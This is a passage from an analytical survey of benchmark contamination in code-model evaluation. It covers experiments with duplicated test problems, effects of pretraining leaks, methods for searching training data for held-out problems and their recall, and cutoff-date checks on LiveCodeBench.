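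MBPP doesn't fit this pattern with either kind of duplicate. With exact duplicates the gain barely reached the unseen half, so it was mostly memorisation. With semantic duplicates it reached the unseen half and then went past it, to HumanEval. ZebraLogic, the set of logic-grid puzzles, is a partial fit. Exact duplicates raised the seen half by 11.5 points and the unseen half by 6.5, while semantic duplicates barely helped, and one way of making them lowered both halves by almost 9 points. (Many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo's RL data, so that split was never clean.)

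The flat control scores are also less informative than they look. Random guessing gets about 24% on TrueDetective, and Olmo 3 started at 28.3%, so it could solve only about 6% of the puzzles without guessing. Fine-tuning could have doubled that share without producing a clear change, because the score would have risen by only about 4 points, with a standard error of more than 3. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of school science questions, and scores on those might not improve even if the model became much better at logic in general. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

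It's also debatable whether the MuSR result shows contamination. One generator produced all the stories from similar trees, so duplicates of 125 stories amount to 125 or more examples of the same kind of puzzle. A benchmark's official training split would provide much the same thing, and few people would object to a developer using it. The model also learned from reasoning written by a teacher. A shorter version of the fine-tuning brought Olmo to about 86% when the teacher was Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on MuSR, and to about 82% when it was GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%. Much of the 20-point gain seems to have come from learning how a better model solves murder mysteries, which is a real but narrow skill.

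### A realistic dose

In those experiments the fine-tuning data consisted only of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran a version that resembles ordinary fine-tuning, in which they replaced 500 of 10,000 general examples with duplicates of MuSR stories. Each of the 125 seen stories had four duplicates, which matches the rate of 4 in 10,000 they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. They trained three base models for ten passes and sampled 20 answers per question.

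| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen stories by 10 to 11 points over clean fine-tuning in all three models, and each difference is statistically significant. So the finding that a small share of duplicates can raise scores across the whole benchmark doesn't depend on one model or one run.

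The Olmo result is the weakest, and the Qwen results are steadier. After five passes, the contaminated and clean versions of Olmo scored the same on unseen stories, and more than half of the final difference came from the clean version's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Each MuSR murder mystery has two suspects, so guessing scores about 50%, and all three base models started between 50% and 56%. They could barely do the task before fine-tuning, and the duplicates were their main source of practice at it. A contest-trained code model starts out much better at utility tasks, so a similar rate of duplicates could have a smaller effect. The rate is also only partly realistic, because Olmo's fine-tuning data contains no duplicates of MuSR. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are far more common than murder mysteries.

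After training on exact duplicates, Qwen3.5 solved every seen story and 75.0% of the unseen ones. After training on semantic duplicates, it solved 77.6% of the seen stories and 74.7% of the unseen ones. Both kinds of duplicate inflated its score on unseen stories by about the same amount, but only the exact duplicates were obvious from the gap between its seen and unseen scores.

### Leaks that predate fine-tuning

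In all of these experiments, the duplicates were in the fine-tuning data. Leaks in the pretraining data would cancel out when the score before fine-tuning is subtracted from the score after it, if fine-tuning didn't change the model's memory of the leaked problems. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and this matters in practice because base models are often contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

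Fine-tuning can erase the effect of a leak. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on data that included test items from several code tasks. After fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean examples for 50 passes, these models did not differ significantly from uncontaminated ones. Without fine-tuning, the contaminated GPT-2 was clearly ahead on every task. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the lead remained after a few passes, then faded.

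Suppose a leak raises a model's score before fine-tuning from 30% to 40%, and fine-tuning takes it to 45% with or without the leak. The true gain is 15 points, but the measured gain is 5. If the contest problems leaked during pretraining and the utility tasks didn't, the measured contest gain would be too small, and the learning would look more general than it was. A leak in the fine-tuning data has the opposite effect.

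Yang and colleagues also tested which parts of a test item have to leak to raise scores. They compared leaks of the input alone, the output alone, both in separate places, and both together. In two larger models tested without fine-tuning, LLaMA 33B and StarCoder, only leaking both together raised scores. On code-writing tasks, the increase was 6% to 22% of the uncontaminated score. If that holds for contest problems, a file of solutions alone would inflate scores less than a page with the problem and its solution together.

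That conclusion needs some caution because the scores measure how closely a program's text and structure match a reference, not whether the program passes tests. Some scores are so low that the programs can't have been useful. GPT-2's 85% relative improvement on one Python measure, for example, was a rise from 1.17 to 2.17 out of 100. The comparisons for the larger models used only 100 items each, and the uncontaminated versions had renamed variables and functions. Renaming might make a program harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memory, although the comparisons for the other three kinds of leak used the same renaming and showed no such drop.

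In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can lower performance on leaked problems (a less complete version of the study first appeared as *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*). They pretrained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on MATH's separate training set. Models that had seen few or no copies got better at predicting the test solutions. Those that had seen more than ten copies got worse, though most of these improved on versions of the problems with new numbers. They were learning some mathematics while forgetting the answers, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the test set. A lower benchmark score after fine-tuning may therefore partly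 reflect forgotten answers, although an evaluator would normally read it as lost ability.

Fine-tuning on clean data can restore the advantage a model gained from leaked test problems, even after further pretraining has mostly erased it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of the MBPP and GSM8K test sets. That version's scores on both benchmarks jumped straight after the exposure, but by the end of pretraining the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. The researchers then trained both versions with SFT or RL on the benchmarks' clean training sets, and the contaminated version scored 2 to 4 points higher in nearly every case.

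An evaluator would have seen nothing wrong with the "before" scores or the fine-tuning data, but would still have overstated the gain by a few points. A lead of that size could be chance for a single model on MBPP's 500 test problems, but it is more convincing because it appeared in almost every comparison.

After SFT, the contaminated model led only on the benchmark that had leaked, but after RL it also led on the uncontaminated benchmarks, including HumanEval, by a smaller margin. A leak of one test set can therefore raise the score on another that never leaked, and an evaluator who relied on the second set would attribute the extra points to transfer. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret the result as real learning from high-quality examples. Format may explain part of it, because the leaked problems used the same prompt as the MBPP evaluation, and the researchers also put HumanEval into MBPP's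 format.

These studies don't support a simple correction for pretraining leaks. The amount of fine-tuning seems to matter, since the leak's effect disappeared when Yang and colleagues used by far the most fine-tuning relative to the size of their models. The number of copies matters too. In the MATH experiments, when the model wrote out its own solutions, scores stayed near the baseline with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply at around 100.

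Scores also depend on how evaluators sample the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that heavily contaminated models lost almost all of their advantage when sampled with more randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to the ordinary setting of 1 cut those models' scores by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination. Scores fell most on long solutions, since a model reciting from memory has to get every token right, and one wrong token can stop it from reproducing the rest. If this carries over to code, a short leaked utility function is easier to recite than a long contest solution, so equal leakage into the two sets would inflate the utility score more.

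The MATH models also lost all of their gains when the problems had new wording or new numbers. This seems to contradict the results for semantic duplicates, but the likely reason is the models' size. Without a leak, they solved practically none of the problems, so they could score only by reciting what they had memorised. Olmo 3 could already solve nearly half of MBPP, and could learn something more general from a reworded problem.

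### Training on the test task

A model can gain a large advantage on a benchmark without any leak. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for practices that bring training closer to a kind of test, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They regard these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish them from training on the test questions. In the three-part division, training on the test task produces a distribution-specific gain, whereas a leak of exact copies produces mainly an item-specific one.

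One study compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After every model was fine-tuned on the same data for each kind of task (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 mathematics problems), the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which is not significantly different from zero. The older models had scored lower mainly because they had less practice at these kinds of task.

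Leaked questions could have given the newer models the same lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked at two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Under the usual scoring, which checks how probable the model finds each answer, newer models had no lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as options A to D, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorised questions should have helped under both formats, which suggests the newer models were better at multiple choice.

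The contamination studies can also be read this way. Training on MuSR stories raised scores on unseen stories as much as on seen ones, which looks more like training on the test task than like a leak. The fine-tuning that removed the effect of GPT-2's leaks did roughly what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did on purpose, giving every model so much practice at the task that earlier differences stopped mattering. In the MATH experiments, by contrast, the leaked problems gave the models no useful practice, and the gains disappeared when the wording changed.

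The same adjustment could help with contest training and utility tasks. Evaluators would fine-tune the base model and the contest-trained model on the same clean set of utility tasks, then compare them on different utility tasks. If the contest-trained model had been ahead only because it had learned to return bare code, or because its training data included a few utility exercises, this extra fine-tuning should remove most of its lead. Any lead that remained would be better evidence that contest training had taught it something general. Too much extra fine-tuning could also erase a real advantage, so it would be best to measure the lead at several points along the way.

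## Searching the training data for held-out problems

Developers who have a model's fine-tuning data can search it for the contest problems and utility tasks they plan to test on. They can then delete the matches, or keep them and count the affected test problems as seen. Most searches look for shared text. In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that these searches miss paraphrased and translated test problems. They proposed a detector that uses a language model instead.

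### One task and three copies

Suppose the utility set contains this invented task: "Read a CSV file and return the average of the numbers in a given column, ignoring empty cells." The body of the reference solution is:

```python
with open(path) as f:
    values = [float(r[column]) for r in csv.DictReader(f) if r[column]]
return sum(values) / len(values)
```

The fine-tuning data contains three semantic duplicates of the held-out problem. The reformatted copy differs only in capitals and spacing. The edited copy says "mean" instead of "average", and its solution uses different variable names. The reworded copy reads "Given the path to a spreadsheet saved as comma-separated text, compute the mean of one field, skipping blanks", and its solution is a single line of pandas, `return pd.read_csv(path)[field].mean()`.

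### Searching for shared text

Exact hashing converts each test problem and training item to lower case, strips out spacing and punctuation, and computes a short fingerprint of the remaining text. Equal fingerprints mean equal remaining texts, so there is no threshold to set. This method finds the reformatted copy but neither of the others, and it would also miss a perfect copy with one extra sentence in front. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) found that exact matching produced no false matches on hand-labelled pairs of mathematics problems but recovered only 7% of the known leaks.

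An n-gram is a run of *n* words or tokens. If $G_n(t)$ is the set of n-grams in a test problem $t$ and $G_n(x)$ the set in a training item $x$, the containment of the test problem is

$$C_n(t, x) = \frac{|G_n(t) \cap G_n(x)|}{|G_n(t)|}$$

Only the test problem's n-grams appear in the denominator, so a copy inside a very long file still scores 1. A common choice is $n = 13$. The CSV task has 18 words and therefore six runs of 13, all of which include the eighth word, "average". Changing that one word reduces the edited copy's containment to zero. With $n = 8$, three of the eleven runs still match, so containment is 27%, well below the 50% that NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) treats as strong overlap. A smaller $n$ would catch more edited copies but also more chance matches.

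A 13-gram search of problem statements also misses any statement shorter than 13 words. One MBPP problem, "Write a function to sort a dictionary by value", has only nine, so the search would miss even an exact copy.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets of n-grams $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A hash function assigns a pseudo-random number to every n-gram, and the algorithm keeps only the smallest number in each text's set. The minimums for two texts are equal with probability $J$, the Jaccard similarity of their n-gram sets. Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each text a signature of 128 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates $J$ with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

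To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the search splits each one into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compares only pairs that match on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity $J$ has a $1-(1-J^r)^b$ chance of doing so. With 16 bands of 8 numbers, the search compares 95% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, 61% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.4.

The original and the edited copy contain 19 distinct three-word runs between them and share 13, so $J$ is 0.68. With Xin's threshold of 0.7, the search would flag the edited copy only when it overestimated $J$ enough to reach the threshold, about a third of the time. The reworded copy shares no three-word runs with the original, so $J$ is 0. MinHash also gives a low score to a short copy inside a long file, which limited the search of StarCoder's data.

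### Comparing the programs

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which loops, function calls and assignments are nodes. The search replaces variable names and constants with placeholders and measures how many subtrees two programs share. With the placeholders in place, the edited copy's solution has the same tree as the reference solution, so the search finds it easily. The pandas line shares almost no subtrees with the reference solution.

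Comparing syntax trees therefore helps find solutions with renamed variables, but not solutions that use another algorithm, another library or (usually) another programming language. It also produces false matches on short functions, which are common in utility tasks and often have the same tree shape by chance.

### Embeddings and a judge

An embedding search takes the lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ that the model produces for two texts and computes their cosine similarity:

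$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The reworded copy would probably score high, because both texts are about averaging a column of a file. A task that asks for the column's median would probably score high too, although its solution is different.

No similarity threshold cleanly separates duplicates from non-duplicates. In the data that Spiesberger and colleagues searched, under 1% of pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of pairs above 0.8. Xin removed mathematics problems at a threshold of 0.80 and found that only 16% of the flagged pairs in the held-out sample were real leaks. The two studies used different embedding models, subjects and definitions of a duplicate, so a threshold that works in one setting may not work in another.

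Embedding models can also cut off long texts. Xin's model read at most 256 tokens per problem, which on Codeforces would often cover little more than the story. NVIDIA splits both texts into overlapping 512-byte pieces and takes the highest similarity between any two pieces, one from each text.

The most reliable method uses embeddings only to retrieve candidate pairs, then has a language model judge whether each pair is a duplicate. The model is given both full texts and a definition of a duplicate, and it returns a verdict, often with a score. The prompt in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence (2026)* instructs the judge to treat similarity scores as "retrieval signals, not conclusions" and allows it to answer "uncertain". Retrieval greatly reduces the number of judgements needed. Comparing the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks with the 240,000 problems used to train X-Coder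 would take 274 million judgements, but judging the 100 closest matches for each task takes 114,000. However, the judge can't catch duplicates that retrieval missed.

| Method | Reformatted copy | Edited copy | Reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Found | Missed | Missed |
| 13-gram containment of the statement | Found | Missed | Missed |
| MinHash on the statement, threshold 0.7 | Found | Borderline | Missed |
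| Syntax tree of the solution | Found | Found | Missed |
| Embedding similarity | Found | Found | Probably found |
| Judge, if the pair is retrieved | Found | Found | Found |

### Statements, solutions and boilerplate

Searching only the problem statements misses solutions posted without them. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues matched an MBPP problem to a training item that is a Java class for reversing the vowels in a word, with no problem statement. If only the solutions are searched, a copied statement with a new solution is missed. NVIDIA searches only the user's side of each training example and lists this among the limits of its method.

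Which part matters more depends on the training method. RL data often contains no solutions, so the statement and the tests are what the developer has to search. In SFT the model imitates the solution, and a match on the statement doesn't guarantee that the solution is any good. Some of the published examples of duplicates have wrong ones:

- A C-style function for the volume of a sphere computes `4/3` with whole numbers, which gives 1, so its answers are a quarter too small.
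- The match for sorting a dictionary by value, written under a Chinese comment, puts the smallest value first, while MBPP's solution puts the largest first.
- In a Codeforces problem about two players eating cakes, Bob should try to keep Alice's total low. The solution in the training data has Bob pick the move that raises it.

Spiesberger and colleagues told their judge to compare only the MBPP tasks, not the solutions, so a "duplicate" in their counts means that the training data contained the task, but not necessarily a correct solution.

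Boilerplate causes the opposite error, false matches. The cake problem includes a stock sentence that limits the total of *n* across the test cases to 5000, and many unrelated Codeforces problems contain the same sentence with a different number. The 15 words before the number contain three 13-grams, so a rule that removes anything with one shared 13-gram would delete a large part of a contest training set. Utility tasks also contain boilerplate, such as import lines and standard instructions.

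Developers deal with this in several ways. NVIDIA removes text that recurs across a dataset before comparing anything. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a model for formal mathematical proofs, automatically confirms a match between normalised formal statements only if they have at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. Developers can also give rare n-grams more weight than common ones.

### How published filters did on real duplicates

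Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that several laboratories have described, added some standard methods, and ran them all on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives the share of duplicate pairs that each method removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
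| Olmo 3's pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code comparison (MinHash, renamed copies, syntax and data flow) | – | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at 0.8 | – | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed about 11%. On MBPP, the combined filters missed more than 99% of the pairs.

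This is a harsh test of the filters, because Olmo's developers had already filtered their data and had probably removed many of the easy copies before Spiesberger and colleagues began. Spiesberger and colleagues also used a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements were different and the problems shared only the algorithm. Some developers would keep those pairs. Without them, the combined filters would have caught at most 30% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1% of the MBPP ones, even if every pair the filters removed was of another type.

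The results also depend on the judge that confirmed the pairs. The judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. On CodeForces, it accepted none of the 46 pairs that people had labelled merely related or unrelated, though a true error rate of 6% could produce that result by chance.

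Spiesberger and colleagues then trained two smaller models to imitate the judge, so that other developers could filter pairs with less compute. The CodeForces version was correct on 97% of the pairs it flagged, in a test where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates. Duplicates are much rarer in real searches. If they made up 1% of the pairs, the same error rates would make only about half of the flagged pairs correct. A small model like this still needs a retrieval step before it, and preferably a second check after it.

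### Measuring a filter's recall

A filter's recall is the share of real duplicates that it finds. The number of matches doesn't measure recall, because a weak filter finds few matches even in badly contaminated data. Developers can measure recall by planting their own duplicates or by labelling real pairs by hand.

NVIDIA planted more than 14,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (science questions). It altered the questions in 13 ways, at up to four strengths, and mixed the altered versions with questions from other benchmarks in the same fields.

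| Share of planted versions found | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all versions | 87.5% | 79.1% |
| Embedding similarity alone, all versions | 61.2% | 47.4% |
| All signals: verbatim copies | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All signals: paraphrases | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| All signals: translations | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| All signals: more abstract versions | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| All signals: versions with words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

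Shared n-grams alone found only about a quarter of the planted versions. The judge flagged just one of the 12,763 unrelated questions.

The overall recall depends on which alterations the developer plants. NVIDIA's list includes changed capitalisation and questions placed among other questions, which are easy to find. It has nothing quite like a contest problem retold with a new story, the most common type in the CodeForces data. The planted questions were also mixed with only a few thousand others, whereas a real search covers millions. The false-positive figure is also too favourable, because a question from a different benchmark is much easier to reject than a problem from the same template with new numbers.

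Hand-labelling avoids these problems but needs careful sampling, since almost all random pairs are unrelated. Xin began with 21,796 candidate pairs that other searches had found, divided them into groups by collection, benchmark and similarity, and drew up to two pairs from each group. Two reviewers labelled the 594 pairs without seeing the scores and agreed on 89% of them. If $w_i$ is the number of candidate pairs that labelled pair $i$ stands for, the estimate is

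$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{duplicates found}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all duplicates}} w_i}$$

This is recall among the candidates only, because a duplicate that none of the searches returned appears in neither sum. Planting duplicates can test the retrieval step, and hand-labelling can test the final decision on realistic pairs, so it makes sense to do both.

For the comparison of seen and unseen problems, recall matters in a particular way. If a share $s$ of the test problems is really seen and the search identifies a share $R$ of those, the group that evaluators call unseen still contains a share

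$$\frac{s(1-R)}{1-sR}$$

of seen problems. When half of the problems are seen, a recall of 75% leaves the "unseen" group one-fifth contaminated, and a recall of 30% leaves it 41% contaminated.

Here $R$ counts problems, not pairs. A search can mark a problem as seen by finding any one of its duplicates, but it must find all of them to clean the training data. Suppose each contest problem has three duplicates and a search finds each one independently with probability 10.87%. It would flag 29% of the problems but leave 89% of the duplicates in the data. A mediocre search is therefore more useful for sorting test problems than for removing duplicates from the training data, though neither figure is good.

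### What developers do now

Text matching is still the usual practice. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases from seven laboratories and found that every named method compares text, and those with a stated size use n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check, and it doesn't explain how the check works. Wu and colleagues report a 13-gram containment check on X-Coder's synthetic prompts. That check would miss reworded contest problems, which are more likely than exact copies to appear in a synthetic set.

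The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models released in November, uses a more refined text search. The search finds shared runs of 8 tokens, extends each match as far as it goes, gives rare n-grams more weight and requires closer matches for short test items. The institute removes any document that scores 0.85 or more. It states that the search will not find paraphrases or translations.

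| Benchmark | Matching documents removed from K2-Horizon's data |
|---|---|
| Codeforces | 3,730 |
| HumanEval+ | 341 |
| MBPP+ | 24 |
| BigCodeBench | 4 |

The 24 MBPP documents are near-verbatim copies. This kind of search can't find independently written functions that do the same job, so these figures don't show that utility tasks barely leak. The institute scanned for 208 benchmarks but cleaned the data only for the 18 on which it reports results. An evaluator who picks a different benchmark as an out-of-distribution set can't rely on that cleaning, but can search the pretraining data, which is public.

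NVIDIA's pipeline for the Nemotron 3.5 models, published in October 2026, is the most thorough recent example. It compares every post-training sample with every benchmark question by shared n-grams and embedding similarity, then passes the closest matches to a judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge gives each match a label, such as "paraphrase" or "style overlap", and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give. NVIDIA removes a sample if its label counts as contamination and its rating is at least 3.

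The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of all questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. Some of the removed samples were MATH-500 problems translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer. Others were Terminal-Bench tasks copied almost word for word into RL prompts, with new file paths and set-up instructions in front. An n-gram search might have found the copied Terminal-Bench tasks, but it would have been unlikely to find the translated MATH-500 problems.

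Even this search has gaps that matter for contest and utility problems. The 30 benchmarks include sets of olympiad and university contest problems, but not LiveCodeBench, on which NVIDIA reports a score, nor MBPP or BigCodeBench. Each search is also set to pass at most 24 candidates per question to the judge. That is enough for a rare leak, but a common exercise such as flattening a list may have hundreds of duplicates, most of which would stay in the training data.

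Developers also have to decide how much to delete around a match. *TrajLong* (2026), which trains models on long records of agents at work, discards the whole record and every question derived from it if any part matches a benchmark. *daVinci-Prover* likewise removes the entire parent example, including all its pieces and copies. Deleting only the matched passage could leave the same solution in a neighbouring piece.

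### An audit of KodCode

Projects often reuse public training sets without searching them again for held-out problems. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) used about 9,100 problems from KodCode, a collection of synthetic coding problems, and tested on HumanEval and MBPP. They first searched their KodCode subset, which had about 10,000 problems meant for RL.

One training problem was a near-duplicate of problem 117 in HumanEval. Both ask for a function `select_words(s, n)` that picks out the words with a given number of consonants, and both use the example "Mary had a little lamb". The solutions differ, so a search of the solutions alone could have missed it. The researchers removed this problem and quarantined 156 rows in total. They stress that not all of these are confirmed leaks, since the group includes uncertain matches and common elementary exercises.

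They also read the published code of four earlier projects that had trained on KodCode. One project loads every row without checking it against benchmarks. Another keeps any row with at least three tests, including the near-duplicate, which has six. The other two published no code for loading this data. This doesn't prove that the earlier models trained on the problem, because their developers may have filtered the data separately. A single leaked problem can also add at most 0.6 points to a HumanEval score. It is more worrying that KodCode's creators had reported 94 possibly contaminated questions in the larger collection, yet a near-duplicate was still in the subset that later projects used.

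### Removing too much

Xin's comparison of removal rules shows the drawbacks of a stricter filter. The audit covered 1.67 million items from sixteen collections of mathematics problems for RL. The precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real leaks) and recall come from collections that were not used to choose the thresholds.

| Rule | Precision | Recall among candidates | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
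| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Shared text | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| Shared text or embedding similarity of 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| Shared text or embedding similarity of 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Existing rule with a judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

In a separate sample, Xin checked every candidate match for each training item before calling its removal a mistake. At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removals were mistakes. The rule with a judge removed six items from the same sample, with no confirmed mistakes and one unclear case. Adding a judge seems much more worthwhile than tuning the threshold, at least in mathematics.

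How serious the 52 mistakes are depends on the definition of a leak. Xin counts a problem that reuses a template with new numbers as a different problem, so removing it is an error. NVIDIA's judge labels such problems "method leakage" and counts them as contamination. Xin doesn't report how many of the 52 were of this kind. Even the most aggressive rule removed less than 1% of the items, and Xin didn't train models to test whether the loss did any harm.

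For utility tasks, the loss could be much larger. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. If so, a perfect filter for the 427 problems in MBPP's cleaned-up version could remove up to 17% of a fine-tuning set. The figure would be lower if many examples duplicated several problems. The deleted examples would be the simplest and most common exercises, such as adding up a list or finding the elements that two lists share.

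A model fine-tuned on the remaining data would get no training in ordinary utility work and might forget some of what it knew. Its utility score could then fall because the filter had removed examples of the skill the test was supposed to measure. An evaluator who didn't know about the filter would attribute the drop to the contest problems.

Evaluators can avoid this by leaving common exercises in the training data and marking the matching test tasks as seen. They should still delete copies of the benchmark itself, which add little practice that other examples don't provide. But the utility tasks left in the unseen group will then be less typical than the full set, because the most ordinary tasks are the most likely to have duplicates. A transfer gain measured on them applies to unusual combinations of library calls and may be different for everyday work.

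## Checks when the training data cannot be searched

Most companies don't publish the data they used for fine-tuning, so outside evaluators can't search it for contest problems or utility tasks. They can still use release dates, because a model can't have trained on a contest problem written after its training ended. They can also give the model half of a problem statement and check whether it completes the rest correctly. If it does, the full statement was probably in its training data.

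### Scores before and after the cutoff date

LiveCodeBench, the collection of recent contest problems, stores the contest date with every problem. Evaluators choose a time window and compute pass@1 only on problems from that window. If a company hasn't published a model's cutoff date, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is the cautious choice because it can only be later than the true cutoff.

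A series of windows can also reveal a leak, because a model trained on old contest problems should show a fall in score at about its cutoff date. Jain and colleagues found such falls on LeetCode problems. An instruction-tuned DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters, released in September 2023, did much worse on problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's score fell after its cutoff in late 2023 (the paper gives October in one place and November in another). Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

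The evidence on Claude 3 Sonnet is inconsistent. The paper lists it among the models with a stark drop, but dates the drop to April 2024 in one passage and April 2023 in another, and elsewhere reports no significant variation for it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, so April 2024 can't be its training cutoff. Perhaps the label also covers a later version of the model.

Small windows make these drops hard to measure. A two-month window contains about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. A drop between two neighbouring windows therefore has to exceed roughly 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. Codestral's 8-point drop comes from much longer windows, but its standard error is probably still 4 or 5 points.

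The largest drop was in DeepSeek's pretrained 33-billion-parameter model, which fell from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about zero on those from September, but this result should be treated with particular caution. Jain and colleagues also rank DeepSeek's models among the best pretrained models on problems from September onwards, so they can solve some new problems. Each month has only about 20 LeetCode problems, and September's may have been unusually hard.

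Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level over time, possibly because people post far fewer AtCoder solutions than LeetCode solutions online. DeepSeek's developers had noticed higher scores on the LeetCode contests of July and August 2023 and acknowledged that those problems might have leaked into the training data.

### Harder problems or a leak

Scores also fall if later problems are harder. A second model can help to separate the two causes, provided that it has had the same exposure to both windows, either because its cutoff is earlier than both or because it is later than both. If model A's cutoff lies between the windows and model B is the control, the estimated effect of the leak is

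$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose model A's score falls from 50% to 35% and model B's from 45% to 38%. The later problems seem to be about 7 percentage points harder, so the leak could account for the other 8 points of A's fall. This comparison requires two models of about equal strength, because harder problems may hurt a weak model more than a strong one.

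LiveCodeBench offers a rough version of this control. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large did not vary significantly over the months, while those of some other models fell at different times, close to their training cutoffs. A sudden rise in LeetCode's difficulty would have lowered all the models' scores at the same time.

Evaluators who have both the base model and the fine-tuned one can use the base model as the control. They compute the fine-tuned model's gain over the base model on old problems and subtract its gain on new ones. If only the old problems could have been in the fine-tuning data, the difference estimates the item-specific gain multiplied by the share of old problems that were in that data. Leaks into the pretraining data mostly cancel out.

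Evaluators can also measure difficulty directly, using the contest site's ratings or the complexity of the accepted solutions. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent routes through the code, of 13.35 for 210 LeetCode programs. Running the programs on the example inputs took 233 steps on average, 103 of them at branches or loops. An evaluator could compute the same figures for solutions from before and after a cutoff date. If the later solutions are longer or have more branches, a lower score on them is weak evidence of a leak.

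*A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* had already used the cutoff dates of GPT models to look for contamination. It took problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, and related the models' pass rates to each problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub. Both relations were statistically significant, and the paper treats them as strong evidence of contamination. Popularity is useful because it approximates the number of copies a model may have seen. But easy problems probably attract more posted solutions, so popularity and pass rate could be linked without any leak. If the link is much stronger for problems from before the cutoff, difficulty alone is a poor explanation.

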